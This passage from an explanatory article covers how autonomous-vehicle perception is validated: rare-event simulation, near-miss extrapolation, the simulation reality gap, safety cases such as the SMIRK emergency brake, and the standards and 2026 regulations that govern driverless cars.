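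The track tests also bypassed perception. The Lincoln received the simulated vehicles' positions by radio, so its network never had to find them in camera or lidar data. The researchers also drew the vehicles into the camera image, but the driving software still used the radioed positions. The experiment therefore measured how well the car planned and steered around vehicles whose positions it was given. The researchers didn't vary the weather when estimating crashes, although Feng and colleagues suggest extending the method to weather if enough data become available.

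They call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the trained traffic gives the same average result as their simulated ordinary traffic. This does not show that the simulated traffic matches a real highway. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, both methods give the same wrong crash rate.

Training errors can also make the car look safer than it is. When the network learned only from tests it had chosen, it could steer testing away from crashes that were hard to evaluate, and the estimated crash rate came out too low. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy that tried hostile manoeuvres 1% of the time. They could detect the error by comparing the estimate with results from ordinary simulated traffic. A developer testing a much safer car might not be able to run enough ordinary simulation to make that comparison.

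### Why rarity is a problem for learning too

Feng and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "curse of rarity". Liu and Feng (2024) later explained it more fully in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They argue that dangerous events are so rare, and driving has so many variables, that most data contain almost no information about those events. In their view, rarity is enough to cause the problem, whether or not the events follow the heavy-tailed distribution that Koopman warns about.

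A neural network learns from small batches of examples, each of which adjusts the network's parameters. If one example in a million is informative, a batch of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of containing one, and batches without one contribute mostly noise. Liu and Feng prove that if the adjustments from uninformative examples average to zero, discarding those examples leaves the average adjustment unchanged and reduces the noise, measured as variance. Under a further assumption, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

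That result suits training hostile traffic, where a safety formula can identify the critical moments. It is harder to apply to a perception network, which must also learn from ordinary images and whose developer may not know in advance which images are dangerous. According to Liu and Feng, common remedies for unbalanced training data work when one class is up to about 1,000 times as common as another, but in safety-critical perception the ratio often exceeds a million. Harmful failures may be even rarer, because they may require several wrong frames in a row.

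The same problem gets worse as the car becomes safer, because there are fewer failures to learn from. Liu and Feng note that importance sampling can also become very inefficient in complex scenes because the weights vary so much, and that many existing methods therefore handle only short scenes with a few moving objects.

### From near misses to crashes

A simulated or real drive can provide information about crashes even if none happens. One common measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stopped van 30 metres ahead has a time to collision of two seconds. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) favours such a measure over judging the car's behaviour as "correct" or "incorrect", which can be difficult. For example, a car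 that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck may have done the right thing.

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and extreme-value theory is a way to extrapolate from one to the other. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The analyst collects all the encounters in which the time to collision fell below a threshold, fits a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to how far below it they fell, and extends the curve to zero, where a crash occurs. If the threshold is $u$ seconds, the probability that a close call becomes a crash is

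$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{close call}) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes how spread out the close calls are, and the shape $\xi$ describes how quickly they become rarer as they get more extreme. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-u/\sigma}$. When $\xi$ is negative, the curve has an end point, and if that point comes before a time to collision of zero, the predicted number of crashes is zero.

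Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds and $\sigma$ is 0.3 seconds. The predicted number of crashes depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape $\xi$ | Predicted crashes per 1,000 close calls |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 31 |

If the true shape is zero and the analyst has 100 close calls, the estimated shape has a standard error of about 0.1, so the analyst could plausibly get any value in the table. With 10,000 close calls, the standard error falls to 0.01, and for the same scale the prediction would usually be between about five and nine crashes. Near-miss methods therefore also need a lot of data, but far less than counting crashes would need for the same precision.

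Researchers have begun to use data from autonomous vehicles for this purpose. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues that used recordings from the vehicles' perception systems to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Later work by the same group added near misses with roadside objects. These studies estimate the risk in traffic and use the vehicles mainly as a source of measurements.

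Using near misses to validate the vehicle itself requires a stronger assumption, that crashes are more extreme versions of the same events. This is plausible when a car follows too closely. It usually brakes in time, occasionally stops with little room to spare, and very rarely fails to stop in time. The assumption is harder to justify for pedestrian detection, because detecting a pedestrian late and missing her entirely are different faults. Late detections produce close calls that range continuously in severity, whereas a complete miss causes a crash if the pedestrian is in the car's path and otherwise leaves no close call in the log.

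The data can therefore leave out the perception failures that matter most. A separate sensor, such as a roadside camera, could record some of them. A company with a large fleet could also test the assumption by predicting its number of injury crashes from its near misses and comparing the prediction with the actual number. Agreement would support the method for injury crashes, but not necessarily for fatal crashes, which may have different causes.

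### Making the network fail as it would on the road

A simulator that tests only planning can supply a list of objects, as Feng and colleagues' simulator did. To test perception, a simulator has to produce camera images and lidar points realistic enough for the network to make the same mistakes it makes on the road. If a simulated pedestrian at dusk has a slightly sharper outline than a real one, the network may detect the simulated pedestrian every time, and the test will miss the fault.

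Engineers at several companies say in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) that a simulator is good or bad only for a given purpose, and that one adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for perception. Lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are especially costly or difficult to reproduce. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) adds that simulators often idealise their sensors by leaving out delays, drift in inertial sensors and satellite signals that bounce off buildings. A simulator that omits these faults cannot be used to test whether a monitor detects them.

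Older simulators draw the world with computer graphics. *SimScale* (2025) divides the newer, data-driven methods into two groups. One group reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions so that the software can show it from other viewpoints. The other uses a video generator, guided by a map or object positions, to create scenes that nobody recorded.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) belongs to the first group. It converts recordings of real drives into drivable scenes in the CARLA simulator and renders them with Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from many small translucent blobs. In one urban scenario, a camera-based driving network behaved more like it had in the real drive when it was shown these graphics instead of CARLA's ordinary ones. That is encouraging, but one scenario can't show how the method handles rain or darkness.

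*SaLF* (2025) measures the gap more directly by running the same driving software on real and simulated versions of 187 highway recordings and comparing the detected objects, the predicted movements and the car's five-second plans. Its simulator came closer to the real results on all three than UniSim, an earlier simulator.

However, average agreement can hide the errors that a safety test is meant to find. If the network misses 1% of pedestrians at dusk on the road and none in simulation, the two sets of results agree for 99% of pedestrians, even though the simulator reproduced none of the misses. A better measure would be how many of the objects the network missed on the road it also misses in simulation.

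Training experiments provide indirect evidence. *NeuralSRender* (2026) used a video generator to make CARLA scenes look more realistic, trained an object detector on the results and tested it on real photographs. The detector's average precision was 19.4 out of 100, compared with 16.7 after training on the original graphics. When the generator received only depth information from the simulator, the score fell to 14.7, so realistic-looking video can be worse training material than the original graphics. A higher score means the detector learned more that is useful on real roads, but it doesn't show that a finished detector would make the same mistakes on generated and real images.

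A network may give the same answer to a real and a synthetic image while relying on different parts of each. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested this with 96 real street photographs, synthetic versions from ten image generators, and three networks that output a steering angle, the drivable area or the lane lines. For each image, their software searched for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The changed pixels show which parts of the image the output depends on, and the researchers compared these parts between the real and synthetic versions.

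On 60 further pairs from scenes that the generators hadn't trained on, agreement between outputs had almost no correlation with agreement in the evidence behind them for any of the three networks. Better visual quality didn't reliably mean higher output agreement either. The generator whose images differed most from their targets had the highest agreement on the drivable area, with an average overlap of 0.58 out of 1, while the one whose images came closest averaged 0.38.

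These results come from a few scenes, and the generators were meant to imitate the computer graphics of the Virtual KITTI dataset, not photographs, so the results may have little bearing on the best reconstructions of real streets. The maps of decisive pixels are also uncertain, because another method of producing them ranked the generators differently for two of the three networks. Safaei and colleagues offer the method as a diagnostic, not as proof of safety. They also tried training generators to preserve the network's evidence, but found no significant improvement.

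### Generated driving worlds

Reconstruction starts from something a car has recorded, but a generated world can extend beyond the recording. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world generator from Google DeepMind (Waymo, 2026). In one demonstration, the simulation first follows a real event, then continues with generated camera and lidar data as the car avoids a vehicle driving the wrong way.

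The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that Genie 3 learned about the world from a huge collection of videos, and that Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data suited to Waymo's sensors. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that the model lets the company explore situations "that were never directly observed by our fleet".

Simulated situations that a fleet has never met are valuable for finding faults. If the car drives into a generated flood, its developers have something to investigate, even if the water isn't perfectly realistic. These situations are much less useful for estimating a failure rate, because the fleet's records give only an upper limit on how often they occur. The developers also have no recordings from the fleet to check the generated lidar data against. Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations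 with the announcement, according to The Decoder.

Mixed tests avoid some of these problems by putting a physical vehicle in a partly simulated world. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared full simulation, two kinds of mixed test and real driving. Using the physical vehicle almost eliminated the differences from real driving in steering and braking, and adding real camera views to the simulated world also reduced perception errors. The experiments used a small-scale vehicle on simple tracks, so the size of the improvement may differ for a full-sized car.

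### What simulation can estimate and what needs road data

The contribution of one kind of scene to the crash rate is the product of three quantities: how often the scene occurs ($f$), how often perception fails in it ($e$), and how often that failure leads to a crash ($c$). Adding up all the scenes gives

$$P(\text{crash}) = \sum_i f_i\,e_i\,c_i$$

In the dusk example, the crash rate of one in 100,000 could be the product of a scene frequency of 0.1%, a perception failure rate of 2% and a 50% chance that a failure causes a crash.

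Simulation is best at estimating $c$, the probability that a perception error leads to a crash. Engineers can insert the same error into 1,000 simulated encounters and measure a 50% crash probability to within about three percentage points. The inserted errors have to last as long as real ones and affect the same objects, but the simulator doesn't need to produce realistic images. When $c$ is very small, measuring it on the road would require observing millions of harmless errors.

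Road recordings are a better source for $e$. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 pedestrians stepping out at dusk, engineers can run each new network on the same recordings, provided the recordings were not in its training data. At a failure rate of 2%, they would expect 200 misses, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. People still have to label the pedestrians that the network missed. Simulated images can add variations, such as a darker coat, but the engineers need real images to check whether the network responds to both in the same way.

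Simulation can also reduce the number of real tests needed for a statistical estimate. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs some tests both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone, then uses the paired tests to correct for the simulator's errors. With unlimited simulation, the number of real tests needed is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired results. An evaluation that would need 1,000 real drives needs 190 if the correlation is 0.9, but 910 if it is 0.3.

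The method works for averages, such as the mean minimum time to collision, but Luo and colleagues do not address rare extremes. If none of the paired real drives contains a crash, those drives can't show how well simulated crashes predict real ones.

Both the scene frequency $f$ and any evidence about scenes left out of the sum have to come from real driving. Omitting a scene has the same effect as setting its frequency to zero. If a hazard missing from the simulator would also make the car crash once in 100,000 encounters, the true crash rate would be twice the estimate. Ordinary driving includes such hazards at their natural frequency, even if nobody has thought of them, but showing that they rarely cause deaths still takes hundreds of millions of miles.

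## How the evidence is combined in a safety case

Sensor tests, monitor tests, simulation and road data each cover part of the problem. A regulator has to judge the whole car, so the developer must show how this evidence fits together. A safety case does this by splitting a claim about the car into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Engineers often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence.

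### One branch of the argument

Suppose a developer claims that the car fails to respond to at most one in 10,000 pedestrians who step out at dusk. The branch for this claim might look like the table below, in which all the figures are invented.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The camera gives a usable image at dusk, or the car detects that it doesn't | Recordings with added faults | Grime builds up too slowly for the check to detect |
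| Training data | The data include enough people in dark clothes at dusk | Counts by light and clothing | Labellers overlooked the people who were hardest to see |
| Network | It misses at most one of these pedestrians in 1,000 | Tests on recordings kept out of training | All the recordings come from one city |
| Monitor | It flags at least 80% of the network's misses | Tests on real misses | Most of the misses happened in daylight |
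| Fallback | The car slows in time after 95% of correct alarms | Track tests | The track was dry |

The earlier formula for unhandled failures combines the last three rows. The monitor fails to detect 20% of the network's misses, and the fallback fails in 5% of the other 80%, so 24% of the misses go unhandled. This means the car fails to respond to 2.4 pedestrians in 10,000. Every part meets its own target, but the car exceeds its limit by a factor of more than two. To meet the limit, the developer could reduce the network's misses to one in 2,400 or raise the monitor's detection rate to about 95%.

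The claim about the monitor depends on three others: its score must rise when the network misses a person, the threshold must suit dusk scenes, and the computer must finish the calculation in time. The first is the hardest to support if the monitor is an out-of-distribution detector, because such a detector does not catch errors on familiar inputs. If such errors make up 30% of the network's misses, the detector can catch at most 70%, and the developer needs another kind of monitor to reach 80%.

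Doubts about individual claims also add up. In the worst case, an assessor who is 95% sure of each of the five claims can be only 75% sure that all five are true. To be 95% sure of the whole branch even then, the assessor would need to be 99% sure of each claim. The assessor could use this confidence in the branch as the prior in conservative Bayesian inference, but the road test can't make up for a prior that rests on weak claims.

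### A published case for an emergency brake

Companies rarely publish complete safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that responds to pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is a rural road with one object at a time. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An autoencoder then checks whether the detected object resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the network detects a pedestrian and the autoencoder accepts the detection.

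The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable argument patterns and a process for producing the evidence. Developers first define the component's role in the vehicle, then derive its safety requirements, prepare the data, train the network, test it on data not used in training, and test it again inside the complete system. Each of these six stages produces its own argument, and together they require 34 documents, datasets and other pieces of evidence.

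AMLAS applies to components that developers train on labelled examples before deployment. Its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). An autoencoder fits AMLAS less well because it learns without labels.

SMIRK's argument assumes that engineers have already given the network the right safety requirements. If those requirements are wrong, the network can meet all of them and still be unsafe. The table shows how the network performed on the verification data in tests run by engineers from a company outside its development team. The percentages are shares of images, except in the last row.

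| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences within 80 metres with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections, and the monitor corrected this by rejecting all the simple shapes, such as pyramids, that the network had mistaken for pedestrians. But the monitor also rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, which raised the number of missed pedestrians in that range almost 18-fold, from 165 to 2,927. An alarm usually makes a driverless car more cautious, but in SMIRK it cancels the braking, so a false alarm can cause a collision.

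In the developers' own tests, the monitor rejected only 21 correct detections in about 135,000. Its rate of wrong rejections was about 90 times higher on the verification data, although both datasets came from the same simulator.

A more serious problem is that SMIRK may have missed more men than the 7% limit allows. Of the 2,762 wrongly rejected detections, 2,546 were of men, 203 were of children and 13 were of women. Borg and colleagues treated children as the most difficult group and showed that SMIRK missed only 0.81% of them within 50 metres. If men and women appear equally often at that range, the counts imply that SMIRK missed between 8% and 9% of the men. It still passed because the average for all pedestrians was 3.2%.

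Once SMIRK's monitor rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object in later frames, so one wrong rejection at 45 metres could prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. The team switched the monitor off within 10 metres because its scores were unreliable there.

In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking hardly slowed the car before impact. SMIRK didn't brake for any of the simple shapes in 13 other scenarios. Repeats with slightly different speeds and positions also passed.

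These tests show that the parts work together, but they can't establish a low failure rate. Even 50 randomly chosen encounters without a braking failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 6%. The team chose the scenarios to cover different combinations of conditions, not to match how often those conditions occur. The simulated road also contains only what the team put there, so the network never had to distinguish a pedestrian from the many ordinary things beside a real road.

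### Caveats about out-of-distribution detection

The October 2025 York review by Hodge and colleagues finds that OOD detection can reveal gaps in the training data, serve as one criterion for release, and monitor the car on the road. But Hodge and colleagues warn against treating the detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still fail in the cases that matter most.

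Hodge and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the intended task and the written requirements. They also describe a feature gap, in which two objects have different meanings but similar shapes or textures. If a detector's features are almost the same for a real person and a lifelike poster of one, a better threshold won't separate them.

Most of the research that Hodge and colleagues reviewed examines how unfamiliar data affect the network, rather than how the network's errors affect the vehicle. They cite a criticism that standard safety-case patterns have the same weakness. The difference matters in SMIRK, where the monitor improved the network's precision but made the vehicle less likely to brake for a pedestrian.

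Hodge and colleagues found that few papers report how long their methods take, and even fewer report the longest time a calculation could take. An average of 20 milliseconds is of little use in a safety case if an occasional calculation takes a second. They also think the usual approximations based on ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are insufficient for most safety-critical use on the road, although developers can still use them during testing.

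### What the standards require

No single standard covers every way in which perception can fail. The four main documents overlap, and developers generally use them together.

| Document | Requirements for the learned component | Requirements for its monitor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control hazards from faults in hardware and software | Detect the fault and reach a safe state in time, with reliability that matches the risk |
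| ISO 21448 | Find and reduce hazards that occur when nothing has broken | Show that it reduces the risk from conditions such as glare |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Justify the safety requirements, data, training and tests | Support the safety argument and keep checking it in service |
| UL 4600 | Fit the component into a safety case for the whole vehicle | State what it can miss and measure whether it works in service |

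ISO 26262 applies if a memory error corrupts the network's weights. It sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, the strictest being fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour, but none for mistakes that a network learned in training.

ISO 21448 covers failures that occur without a malfunction, such as a working network missing a woman in a dark coat. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Borg and colleagues describe this last step as estimating how likely the car is to meet unknown hazardous scenarios, a likelihood that simulation alone can't establish. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the system too much, but excludes deliberate attacks.

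ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both approaches to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It adds detail on datasets and AI-specific safety arguments, on which the older documents give developers less guidance.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, focuses on the safety case itself. It requires independent assessment and indicators that show whether the argument still holds once the vehicle is in service. It doesn't prescribe a kind of sensor or a maximum crash rate. None of these documents sets a permitted miss rate for pedestrians, so complying with any of them doesn't mean that the network has reached a universal safety level.

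### The law in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, with the same requirements under two treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in the 1958 treaty recognise each other's vehicle approvals, while the 1998 treaty, which the United States, Canada and China use, has no mutual recognition. A country that votes for a regulation under the 1998 treaty must then consider it through its own rule-making process, so the American vote didn't change American law.

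The version under the 1958 treaty, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than one-fifth of them object. The earliest it is likely to take effect is therefore late January 2027, although some reports in June expected this to take about a month.

Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and must show that their simulators and other test environments are credible, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also monitor and report on the cars' performance after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an index page for the 1998-treaty version, lists a comprehensive safety case among the requirements, along with virtual, track and road tests. The forum's November agenda included guidance on how to structure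 the case (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

The rules set no single crash rate that every car must meet. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the draft relies on the safety case instead. The draft required the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. If careful drivers had half the average American death rate, the word "careful" would double the length of a zero-failure test at 95% confidence, from 275 million miles to 550 million.

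The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the EU's approval rules. As adopted in 2022, it gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but manufacturers can justify another measure. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. No manufacturer could do this before release, so the safety case has to combine several kinds of evidence to argue that the vehicle meets the target.

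In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves much of the approval process to later regulations, and the government has been planning for the full system to operate from the second half of 2027.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards without prior federal approval. Those standards require no safety case for the driving software and set no limit on its perception errors. States can impose their own permit conditions, as California does.

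| Rules | Safety case before release | Numerical safety target | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185, not yet in force | Required | No single figure | Required |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Safety documentation for an authority to assess | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as guidance | Manufacturers must report |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Depends on later regulations | None in the Act | The government must monitor general performance |
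| US federal rules | Not required | None | Companies must report certain crashes |

### Scrutiny and false reassurance

Supporters of safety cases argue that a written argument exposes assumptions that engineers would otherwise leave unstated. If a developer writes that the monitor catches 80% of misses at dusk, a reviewer can ask how many of the tested misses happened at dusk. Borg and colleagues allowed this kind of scrutiny by publishing their counts for each type of pedestrian, without which nobody outside the project could have noticed how often the monitor rejected men.

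But the same case shows how an orderly argument can give false reassurance. The team used separate verification data and independent testers, produced all 34 pieces of evidence, and concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. A reader who checked only that each claim had supporting evidence would have accepted that conclusion.

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had treated the work largely as paperwork.

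Developers of autonomous vehicles face a similar temptation, since they write the safety case to obtain approval and can choose which evidence to present. Secrecy makes the problem harder to correct. SMIRK will never run on a road, yet its industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what.

Approval under the new UN rules won't settle the matter either. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes the rules but describes them as the start of an evolving framework. Much will depend on whether assessors can examine the raw results and refuse approval. A useful rule would be to specify in advance what finding would refute each claim.

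### Revising the case in service

A claim with a stated limit can be shown to be false long before anyone is hurt. Suppose the claim is that the network misses at most one in 1,000 pedestrians at dusk. Reviewers label 10,000 dusk encounters with pedestrians from the fleet and find 20 misses. If the true rate were within the limit, the chance of finding at least 20 would be at most about 0.3%. The developer should then treat the claim as false, even if all 20 pedestrians were unharmed.

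Reviewers also need to label a random sample of recordings without alarms to test the claims about both the network and the monitor.

Alarms can show which other claims need attention:

| What the fleet records | Claim in doubt |
|---|---|
| Many alarms from cameras of one age | The cameras stay clean and aligned |
| Unfamiliar road signs in a new city | The training data cover the ODD |
| Dusk encounters three times as common as expected | The estimated crash rate is correct |
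| Correct alarms that come too late | The fallback has time to work |
| Frequent alarms on empty roads | Stopping after an alarm reduces the overall risk |

After retraining, the monitor may raise fewer alarms because the network handles more scenes or because the monitor has become less sensitive. Developers can tell which explanation is right by replaying old recordings in which they know the network was wrong.

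When a claim fails, the fastest response is usually to narrow the ODD, as Waymo did when it stopped freeway service. The car can then keep operating under the claims that still hold while engineers work on the fault. Waymo's school-bus recall showed that releasing an update isn't enough, so the repair needs its own claim, with evidence from variations of the original failure.

A lasting shift in the data affects much more of the argument. Hodge and colleagues advise that it will probably require retraining the network, after which developers must return to the system specification and update the ODD and the safety case. The monitor may need retraining too. If it keeps learning after deployment, it can come to behave differently from the version the assessors approved.

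The tree helps developers decide which evidence to replace. If they retrain the network to detect more people at dusk, their tests of the camera's alignment remain valid, but they have to repeat the network's tests and measure the monitor's miss rate again. The braking tests can stay in the case only if alarms still arrive as early as they did before.
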